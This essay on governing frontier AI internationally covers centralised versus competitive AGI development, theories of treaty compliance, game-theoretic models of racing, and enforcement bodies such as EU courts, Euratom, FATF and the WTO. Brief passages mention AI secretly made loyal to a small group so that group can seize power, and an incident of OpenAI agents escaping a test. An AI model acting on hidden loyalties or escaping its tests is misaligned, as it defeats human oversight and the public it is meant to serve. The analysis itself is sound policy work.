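Private companies still control most frontier AI, so several outsiders can check it. Amazon's researchers could find the weakness in Fable 5, and Anthropic could refuse some military uses of its models. If the government took over development, outside researchers might never see the models, and staff who objected to how a model was used would be defying their own employer.

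*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a single western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought assumes that the project would work closely with the US government. The project would have no western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and it would be less independent of the government than several companies would be. Forethought worries that a small group could secretly make the AI loyal to them and use it to seize power.

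Letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them could reduce these dangers, as could legal limits on what the project itself may do. But the government could later drop such rules, whereas rival companies have to compete to survive.

There is also a serious case for centralising. Companies racing each other have a reason to neglect safety, and merging them would end that race. A single project could use the government's best security and would have fewer systems to defend. It could also pool the West's computing power, which might give it a large enough lead over China to slow down when the technology became most dangerous.

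Forethought has doubts about each of these benefits. Regulation could limit racing between companies, and competition sometimes encourages developers to make safer products. China might respond with a central project of its own and try harder to steal the American models. Overall, Forethought calls it very unclear whether to centralise, but leans against it because of the concentration of power.

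The environmental evidence gives this view some support. Konisky and Teodoro cite a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". People who want strict regulation might therefore prefer private ownership. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), however, Konisky says that privatisation could be one solution, but that stronger incentives and practical help for public agencies might also work. Private ownership also adds less oversight where regulation is weak, as it is for AI in the United States. For now, centralisation there would mostly remove competitors and independent staff rather than a regulator.

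Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is more favourable to government control, but in a different scenario, where the first AGI project might turn into a world government. In that case, it would prefer the project to be led by governments rather than a company, and by a coalition of democracies rather than one country. The arrangement would be temporary, and each member would have a fixed share of the votes. Partner governments could then do some of the checking that competitors and regulators do now. Countries outside the coalition would receive a share of the benefits and assurances about their sovereignty but, like the rivals in Patell and Guest's model, they would have to decide whether to believe those assurances.

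## Why would a state obey a body that cannot force it?

Governments often comply with treaties that nobody can force them to keep. Some scholars think states comply only when it suits them, while others think states mostly try to comply and sometimes fail. This disagreement matters for AI because a treaty designed for well-meaning governments could fail badly if one decides to cheat.

### The sceptics

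The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner hold that a state complies with international law when its leaders see an advantage in doing so. They argued this in a 2005 book and defended it in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021). On their account, legal rules describe the patterns that self-interested states settle into when they deal with each other repeatedly. A country may leave its neighbour's fishing boats alone because it wants the same treatment for its own. This can last for decades, but it may end when one country becomes much stronger or loses interest in fishing.

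Goldsmith and Posner think international law is real, and that treaties are useful because they tell each side what the other expects. They accept that leaders may want to obey the law for its own sake, but they left that motive out of their theory because it can't explain why states comply with some rules and break others. They expect cooperation between two states to be sturdier than cooperation among many.

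They see support for their view in recent events, such as Russia's annexation of Crimea and the United States' disabling of the World Trade Organization's appeals body. But they admit that their book did not predict these events, and its central idea is hard to test. If a state's interest is whatever its leaders prefer, someone can nearly always find an interest that explains what the state did.

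In *The Promise of International Law*, Andrew Guzman starts from the same assumptions about self-interest as Goldsmith and Posner but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that rational states value a reputation for keeping their word. A state that breaks one treaty may struggle to find partners for the next, which should restrain a government that expects to need them.

### Breaches without bad intent

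Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove either this assumption or the sceptics' view. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to decide, for example, how much credit Iraq deserves for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia after it had invaded Iran and Kuwait.

The assumption that states usually comply with treaties is still plausible. Officials don't have time to reassess every treaty, so they usually follow the existing rules. Their government also helped to write the treaty, often after long arguments among its own ministries, and is unlikely to have signed one it expected to break routinely. Many officials also feel that they ought to obey the law.

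Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. More often, states fall short because the treaty's wording is unclear, they lack money or expertise, or the change takes longer than the negotiators hoped. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without technical help, so punishing them would not have produced the reports.

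They also argue that a treaty can survive some cheating, much as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it slightly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed early-warning radars only near a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia, and claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States would not move forward on later arms agreements until the issue was resolved, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute.

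The United States could be patient because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence. A secret AI project might leave its rivals less time.

Ambiguity could also be harder to manage in AI. The ABM Treaty banned tests of certain missile-defence components, and the Reagan administration wanted to test equipment for a defence system in space. A legal unit in the Defense Department approved tests when, for example, the equipment was too weak to work as a component. Outsiders couldn't necessarily see such limits, and the unit's rules were secret. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government that claimed its AI model lacked some forbidden ability would face similar disbelief.

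### Treaties that ask for little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties but think this proves little. They compare states to the orchestras of a school district that has cut rehearsals. These orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a rival district that kept its rehearsals, but they may be playing easier music. Similarly, states tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort.

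Downs and colleagues compare treaties by their "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A promise to carry on as before has no depth and needs no enforcement. States usually gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need a stronger threat of punishment.

In their model of a trade agreement, the retaliation needed to prevent cheating grows quickly as tariff cuts get deeper. Two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and consider lowering them, with future gains discounted at 5% per period. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

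Cold War arms control provides some evidence for the argument. A 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly the level the two sides already had or were building. The later SALT II treaty allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and several navies broke it. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships like them.

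But some deep treaties have worked without formal penalties. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these because the Soviet system was already collapsing. That reason seems less convincing for the missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved.

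Their best example of enforcement is oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were several times the legal limit. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships carry for balance. Nearly all owners complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

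However, the new rule made violations easier to detect as well as more expensive. An inspector can check a tank in port but may be unable to trace an oil slick to a particular ship. The case therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty alone.

Chayes and Chayes reasonably answer the charge that treaties are shallow by pointing out that some start that way and grow. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out. But the deeper obligations came with restrictions on trade with countries outside the agreement, so the example doesn't settle the argument. An AI treaty could begin with shared testing standards, but good compliance with them would be weak evidence that governments would later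 give up a military advantage.

### Exclusion as punishment

States can be punished without a world police force. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes how legal systems can enforce rules by outcasting offenders, which means denying them the benefits of cooperation. The medieval Church did this when it excommunicated people who disobeyed it. International bodies often decide who has broken a rule and leave the member states to exclude the offender.

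A body with no army can still influence states by excluding them from the benefits of cooperation, but Hathaway and Shapiro identify several limits. Exclusion works only if the other members can detect the violation and take away something the offender values. By 2011, Burma's military government was already so isolated that outsiders had little left to withhold. Exclusion also disrupts the cooperation it is meant to protect, and too much of it can bring down the whole arrangement.

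Powerful states are the hardest to exclude because everyone else loses more by cutting them off. The small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization case against American restrictions on internet gambling. An arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The permitted sanction was far smaller than Antigua and Barbuda had requested, and the country bought 58% of its imports from the United States.

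Outcasting works best when the excluding states don't need the target country's cooperation. They can refuse to sell it chips whether or not it agrees. But if they order it to stop training a model on chips it already owns, it can ignore them, and they may then have to choose between giving up and using force.

### When an agreement enforces itself

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett argues that treaties on shared resources such as fisheries and the atmosphere must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

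States have good reason to keep some agreements even when nobody can force them to. In what game theorists call a coordination game, each state wants to do what the others do. Once countries have agreed on a radio frequency for ships in distress, none of them gains by using another. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two states does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both comply.

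Cooperation can become possible when states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two states agree to hold back on a dangerous kind of AI development. In each round, a state receives R if both hold back, T if it cheats while the other holds back, and P if both race, where T > R > P. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

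Both states hold back until one discovers that the other is cheating, and after that both race forever. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheater receives T for k rounds and P from then on. The total values are:

- holding back: R / (1 − d)
- cheating: [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

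The table sets R = 3 and P = 1 and compares a modest payoff for cheating with a large one. The payoffs are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Lowest d if discovery takes 1 round | Lowest d if discovery takes 4 rounds | Longest delay that still deters cheating at d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 13 rounds |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 rounds |

When detection is slow, a cheating state collects the prize for longer and is punished later, when the punishment counts for less. A larger prize makes any delay more dangerous. With d at 0.95, two states could tolerate inspectors who took 13 rounds to discover a modest violation, but they would need a violation that brought the large prize to be discovered within two rounds.

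How soon cheating is discovered matters even more when punishment eventually ends. At the same value of d and with the large prize, deterring cheating takes 12 rounds of punishment if it is discovered after one round, and 49 if it is discovered after two. If discovery takes three rounds, no punishment is long enough to deter cheating.

An international body can be useful without being able to punish anyone. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that, in research based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the main role of international institutions is to tell states who is complying. Inspectors who report quickly shorten the time a state can cheat before other states punish it.

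The states also have to be willing to punish. In the model, the state that was cheated gets P instead of R during the punishment, so both sides would gain by forgiving early, and a cheater who expects forgiveness has less to fear. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore allowed only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate. He found that treaties could help little when many countries shared a resource. This is a little encouraging for AI, since most frontier developers are in two countries.

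Getting states to join is a separate difficulty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, since heavy penalties for members achieve little if the important states stay out. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders may keep penalties low on purpose. In trade, leaders know that a domestic industry may one day press them to break the rules, and they want to be able to do so without a heavy penalty. Leaders negotiating about AI might want the same freedom in a future military emergency.

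Even a treaty that satisfies the condition could fail, because racing is also stable if each state expects the other to race. The folk theorem shows that repeated games can have a huge range of stable outcomes. *International Law Again, Part II*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a joke that the theorem supplies a rationale for practically anything. Mutual restraint can last when the condition is met, but the states still have to trust each other enough to start.

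### If the winner can't be punished

The calculation depends on there always being a later round in which to punish a cheater. That may not hold for AI if one state gains the dominance that rivals fear in Patell and Guest's scenario. Such a state would have little reason to fear retaliation or care about its reputation, since it would no longer need willing partners.

Let w be the chance that a cheater gains lasting dominance before the others react, and suppose that it then receives T in every later round. The condition becomes

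d^k ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − w)(T − P)].

The left side is always below 1, so once w reaches (R − P) / (T − P), restraint fails however patient the states are. This threshold is 50% for the modest prize and about 10.5% for the large one. With the large prize, a government that saw a one-in-nine chance of permanent victory would therefore cheat even if it expected everyone to punish it forever after a failed attempt.

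Fear makes states even less willing to obey. A state that holds back while its rival wins might permanently lose its independence, which could be far worse for it than a race. Even a government that would prefer mutual restraint may start a secret programme because it suspects that the other side has one. A treaty between governments with these beliefs would need a way to find and stop a forbidden project before it succeeded, because the threat of punishment afterwards would do little to deter them.

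Lasting dominance is not certain, though. A rival might copy the breakthrough within months or steal the model's weights, and a country with nuclear weapons might remain too dangerous to attack. If governments expect a lead in AI to be temporary, the original condition applies, and detecting violations quickly and responding by cutting off trade or technology might be enough to make them comply.

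### If reckless development endangers the builder

Cheating also becomes less attractive if it could destroy the cheater. Suppose that each round of reckless development has a chance q of causing a disaster that costs the builder L. The expected payoff from cheating falls from T to

(1 − q)T − qL.

If this is no larger than R, holding back is better even without punishment. If L is 100, a 2% risk of disaster is enough to cancel the modest prize, and a risk of a little over 14% is needed to cancel the large one.

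A disaster caused by AI might spread beyond the country that built the system. If a rival is already racing, a state that holds back could suffer the same disaster and also fall behind. Each government may therefore want to hold back if the other does and race if the other races. That is a coordination game, and the approach of Chayes and Chayes suits it much better than it suits a prisoner's dilemma. Governments would mainly need clear rules and convincing evidence that the other side was holding back. They could share safety research and help each other comply, with less need for heavy penalties.

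All this depends on what governments believe about their own projects. A government may think that AI is dangerous in a rival's hands but that its own engineers can control it, which gives it a strong reason to race for the full prize. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 is some evidence against that confidence, but the incident was small, and a determined government could blame it on the company's carelessness.

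Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. A widely shared belief that reckless AI development is suicidal might therefore achieve more than a penalty clause. But they add that policymakers know little about how to deliberately change another government's preferences.

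A government might believe that AI could bring it dominance but also cause a disaster. If it valued dominance at 1,000 and a disaster at −100, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 90% before it would choose to hold back without the threat of punishment. If it valued the disaster at −10,000, a risk of about 9% would be enough. Two governments could therefore read the same safety research and reach opposite conclusions, and a treaty between them would break down if either thought the risk worth taking.

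## Which international bodies come closest to a regulator's power?

Downs and colleagues expect a demanding treaty to need a threat of punishment. Most treaties lack one, but a few international bodies can fine a government, make foreign banks wary of dealing with the country, or help to keep its airlines out of other countries' airports. The European Union comes closest to having a regulator's power. Its court has fined two member states €1 million a day, and its officials collected the money although both governments refused to pay.

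### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Their co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

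Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

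Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared those with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms. Only enforcement mechanisms, meaning specific sanctions that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a financial penalty or expulsion, were associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, possibly because trading partners can punish each other anyway. An article on drug-resistant infections, *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, points out that trade rests on an exchange of concessions, whereas governments have no comparable stake in how other governments treat their own citizens.

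These results support Downs and colleagues only weakly. Governments choose which sanctions to accept, and may accept them mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. The team also had to pool very different outcomes, from child labour to trade flows, so it converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, so even a tiny effect can have a large z-statistic if the dataset is huge. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some of the treaties that seem to have failed may just lack good studies. Even in trade, where studies are plentiful, results vary. *Does the WTO promote trade?* collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found a positive effect on average, but the estimates depended strongly on how each study was done.

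The review left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes the main Cold War arms agreements and would exclude an AI agreement between the United States and China. It does hint that treaties negotiated in small groups worked better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries.

Treaties also seemed to have their largest effects around the time they were signed. Hoffman writes in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none. He thinks the negotiations change how governments behave. But governments may change their laws before they ratify, which would make the effect of ratification look smaller than it is.

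### EU fines on Poland and Hungary

An EU member consents to the EU treaties when it joins, but on many subjects a large enough majority of governments can later pass laws that bind it without its consent. In 2015 a majority outvoted Hungary on a plan to share out asylum seekers, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected Hungary's challenge.

If the European Commission thinks a government is breaking EU law and can't persuade it to stop, it can take the government to the EU's Court of Justice. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission can bring a second case and ask for fines. The court can also issue urgent orders before it decides the first case, and fine the government for each day it disobeys them.

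Hungary lost its first case at the Court of Justice of the European Union in December 2020, for restricting access to asylum and removing people unlawfully. Hungary changed little, and in June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Asylum policy*, 2024). The legal note *Case C-123/22 Comm'n v. Hung. (CJEU)* puts the lump sum at more than 191 times what the European Commission had requested and the daily fine at more than 61 times, which implies that the Commission had asked for about €1 million and €16,000 a day.

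When Hungary refused to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules, the European Commission began deducting the money from EU funds due to Hungary (Los Angeles Times, *Hungary refuses to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules*, 2024). An EU fine has more force than most international judgments because the Commission can collect it from money it already holds, without the state's cooperation.

The court had already done the same to Poland. In July 2021 it told Poland to suspend parts of a judicial reform, including a disciplinary chamber for judges, and in October it added a fine of €1 million a day. Poland changed the law in summer 2022. The court later accepted that the change met much of its order and halved the daily fine from April 2023. At those rates, the fines totalled about €556 million before interest when the case ended in June 2023.

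Poland challenged about €320 million in deductions, including interest, for the period after its new law took effect. It argued that the Commission should not have collected anything for that period because Poland had repealed the disputed rules, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Poland's Constitutional Court had declared the fine unconstitutional, but the EU's General Court held that this did not cancel the debt, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). Poland's new government blamed its predecessor but still planned to appeal, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland under former government* (2025).

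Collecting a fine is easier than stopping the conduct it punishes. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to halt mining at Turów, an open-pit coal mine near the Czech border, but Poland kept mining. The fines had reached €68.5 million by the time Poland and the Czech Republic settled the dispute in February 2022. The Commission also recovered that sum by deduction, and the General Court later ruled that the settlement did not cancel the fines, according to Agence Europe's *Turów mine, Poland had to pay daily penalty imposed by EU Court*.

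Hungary has held out for longer. Its fines had reached €930 million by June 2026, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. Viktor Orbán lost power after the April election, but his successor as prime minister, Péter Magyar, also wants strict border controls. The fine was still running on 2 December, when the total would have been about €1.1 billion. The new government hoped for a deal, while Brussels insisted on full compliance, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

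The chance of punishment (p in the condition p × F > G) is close to 100% here, since nobody disputes what Hungary is doing. The daily fine adds up to €365 million a year, less than 0.2% of Hungary's economic output. Two governments in a row have apparently thought the policy worth that much, which is easier to understand given that taxpayers pay the fine while politicians gain the votes.

Members can also resist penalties. Magyar wants the fines refunded, along with about €2 billion that Hungary lost from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. He expects to succeed because the EU budget needs unanimous approval, according to Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate*.

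Large EU members have fared better when other governments, rather than a court, decided whether to punish them. In 2003 France and Germany both broke the EU's limit on budget deficits, and the other finance ministers voted to suspend the penalty procedure. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice fined France €20 million for letting its fishing fleet land undersized fish, plus nearly €58 million for every further six months that this continued. Unlike the ministers, the judges didn't need France's goodwill in later negotiations. But no EU institution can keep a member from leaving, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

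### Nuclear inspectors with power over companies

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has the same members as the EU, and the European Commission carries out its inspections. Its safeguards check that nuclear material stays in its declared use, and are separate from those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors deal directly with the companies and laboratories that hold the material, and they have a right of access to places, records and staff. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's court for an order and, in an emergency, issue one itself.

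Euratom's sanctions escalate from a warning to loss of financial or technical help, then up to four months under outside administration, and finally removal of nuclear material. Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil industries, so the threat to remove it is unusually credible. If a government ignores a Commission directive on safeguards, the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lets the Commission take it to court without the usual preliminary steps.

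The Commission used the administration power in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Lingen, Germany. On 8 May workers left a pallet of containers holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium outside, next to a storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three days later another employee assumed the containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels and loaded them onto a lorry. The containers were flown to Seattle as ordinary freight. The company's American sister plant discovered the uranium in a routine radiation check on 15 May, and the German company told the Commission the next day.

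The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) accepted that nobody had meant to divert nuclear material, and noted that the plant's last full stock check had found a discrepancy of only about 0.1%. It still imposed the second-harshest sanction, putting the company under an administrator for the maximum four months. The administrator could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards. The decision came eleven weeks after the company's report.

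Euratom's action was very close to what a national regulator does. In one respect it went further than the FAA did with Boeing, because it put an outside administrator in the company with power to give orders. But Germany had to agree on who the administrator would be, and the company had confessed and had no government defending it. A state determined to protect a secret project would have behaved differently.

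Euratom has also acted against a nuclear-armed state. In 2004 the European Commission ordered the United Kingdom to plan how to account properly for the nuclear material in an old storage pond at Sellafield, where inspectors couldn't do adequate checks. However, Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, as quoted in a Commission proposal, bars safeguards from covering material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment.

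### A list that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It can't fine anyone, and no treaty obliges a country to follow its standards. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them, and a "black list" of countries that aren't cooperating. Regional partner bodies evaluate countries that never joined the FATF, so a country can be listed without having accepted any obligation to the FATF.

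The FATF does not formally restrict payments when it grey-lists a country, but private banks abroad become more cautious because their own regulators may punish them for handling criminal money. They check transfers from the country more closely, cut credit or close the accounts its banks use for international payments.

Researchers disagreed for years about whether listing a country has much effect. A study of 38 tax havens and another of 126 countries found little effect, but annual data can easily hide a sudden change. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a large fall in money coming into listed countries. According to BusinessNow.mt, the estimated falls were 3% of GDP for direct investment, 2.9% for investment in shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other investment.

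More recent estimates are smaller. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) first compared each listed country's inflows with a prediction based on other economic data, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They then looked for a sudden break when the FATF published its decision, since banks may react to rumours beforehand, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, the first range amounts to a fall of $650 million to $1.3 billion a quarter. The loss to the economy is probably smaller, because inflows are not income.

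After a country leaves the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Because some of the loss lasts, countries are more eager to avoid the list, but those already on it gain less from reform.

Lagarda and Verastegui also warn that their results don't show whether money laundering fell. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI body that graded countries could face the same problem, since it is easier for a government to pass a law on model testing than to make the tests effective.

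The effect is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, which depend more on foreign banks. Turkey, a large economy and an FATF member, was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024. The United States failed the standard on identifying companies' real owners in a 2016 evaluation, but its better marks elsewhere kept it off the list. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to. The FATF's members decide by consensus, so several large states would have had to agree to blacklist Russia.

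### Airlines that can't land

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It can't ground an aircraft, and a state that doesn't want to follow a standard can usually just notify ICAO of the difference. The pressure to comply comes from countries that other states' airlines want to fly to.

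The United States is the most important of these. The FAA assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO standards. If one fails, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States, and American airlines can't use their own flight codes to sell seats on those airlines' flights. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014. India's government had already approved hiring 75 more full-time inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015. India is a large state with nuclear weapons, but its airlines wanted American passengers, and meeting the standards threatened nothing the government considered vital.

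The same tool worked against the United States in the 737 MAX case. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Neither China nor Europe needed American consent, because each was deciding what could fly in its own airspace. But China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and no international judge checked whether safety or the dispute explained the delay.

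Withholding access has little effect on a state that has already lost most of it, as Russia's case shows. In 2022 Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back hundreds of aircraft from Russian airlines. Russia registered many of them itself and kept flying them. The EU banned 21 Russian airlines on safety grounds, and ICAO raised a formal safety concern. But the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, so its ban had almost no further effect on the airlines, and flights inside Russia continued.

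### Permission to retaliate

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets one government take another before a panel of independent experts. If the panel finds a violation and the losing government doesn't correct it in time, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it. This works only if the winner is strong enough for those tariffs to hurt, and Hathaway and Shapiro found in their work on outcasting that Antigua and Barbuda was not.

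In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO's appeals judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them made in politically important states. Bush withdrew the tariffs that December.

Even so, he had kept them for about 20 months without any penalty. Under WTO rules, retaliation may only match the harm done to the winner, and it doesn't make up for harm done before the deadline to comply. If a government gains $1 billion a year from an illegal tariff, and retaliation starts after three years and costs it $1 billion a year, it loses its gain from the fourth year onwards but keeps the first $3 billion. The WTO therefore lacks the power to impose a penalty larger than the gain.

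A rich state can also pay to put off a change. Brazil won a long case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 it gained the right to retaliate by about $829 million in the following year. Rather than change the subsidies right away, the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It ended the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

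The WTO was unusual in having a court of appeal whose rulings states could hardly block. Its Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three judges to hear a case. From 2017 the United States refused to approve new judges, complaining that the body had exceeded its authority. By December 2019 only one judge was left, and now there are none. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The EU, China and several dozen other members have set up a substitute for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

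In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs that the Trump administration had justified on national security grounds. The Biden administration said the WTO had no business judging what American security required, and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no judges. The two administrations disagreed about a great deal but took much the same view of an international judge, and that view would be hard to reconcile with outside rulings on military AI.

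### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by forbidding members to trade ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. Members can speed up the agreed cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds them all, although they have preferred to act by consensus. Every country has now joined, and the Earth.Org article *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of these chemicals. It is hard to say how much of that the trade ban achieved, because industry had also found affordable substitutes.

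Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, while foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production of the main ones ended in 2000. More recently, scientists who measured the air in Korea and Japan traced much of a rise in emissions of one banned chemical to eastern China. Emissions fell after they published the evidence and Chinese officials acted against illegal producers. The scientists could detect the problem without entering a Chinese factory, but a secret AI project leaves no similar trace in the air to measure.

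### How the six regimes compare

| | Binds without consent | Compels information and entry | Stops an activity | Penalty larger than the gain | Independent decision | Prevents exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Partly | Partly | By order only | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Euratom (civil sites) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |
| FATF | In effect | Partly | No | For some economies | No | In effect |
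| Aviation | In effect | Partly | Flights abroad only | Sometimes | Rarely | In effect |
| WTO | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | No | Trade only | Sometimes | No | Partly |

"In effect" means that a country has no legal duty to obey, but refusing to join, or leaving, doesn't protect it. If Turkey had left the FATF in 2021, foreign banks would still have treated it with suspicion. The two regimes with the weakest legal basis are therefore the hardest to escape, and they also give a state the least protection from a biased decision. The EU and Euratom offer independent judges, but a government has to accept their authority first.

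### Which of these conditions exist for AI

Every regime that has changed a government's behaviour could withhold something that government wanted, such as EU funds, foreign capital, landing rights or export markets. For AI, the obvious equivalent is advanced chips, which nearly every country has to import. Access to cloud computing and foreign customers could also be withheld. Proposals to certify whole countries as safe places to develop AI would copy the aviation model. But American companies design most of the leading chips, so a threat to withhold them would work best against countries without frontier developers. To put pressure on the United States, other governments would have to rely mainly on restricting access to their own markets, as China and Europe did with the 737 MAX. That could badly hurt an American AI company but hardly affect a model built for the Pentagon.

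National courts also help enforce EU law. Judges apply it in ordinary cases and can set aside a domestic law that conflicts with it, so a government that defies the EU may have to defy its own courts as well. This is partly why Poland's attack on judicial independence was so serious for the EU. Only the EU has anything similar for AI, but its AI Act excludes systems used solely for defence.

Poland and Hungary also joined a union that already had a common market, a shared budget and decades of case law, and leaving it would cost them far more than any fine. No AI body pays governments money that it could hold back. The United States and China trade heavily, but they have been trying to depend less on each other for advanced chips and AI, so over time each has less to withhold from the other.

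Military programmes are a further obstacle because most of these regimes were never meant to cover them. The EU treaties leave national security to each member. The main aviation treaty applies only to civil aircraft, and WTO rules let a government act to protect its essential security interests. Euratom's inspectors can take over safeguards at a private fuel plant in Germany, but they have no right to check the material in France's nuclear warheads.

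## What has weapons inspection achieved?

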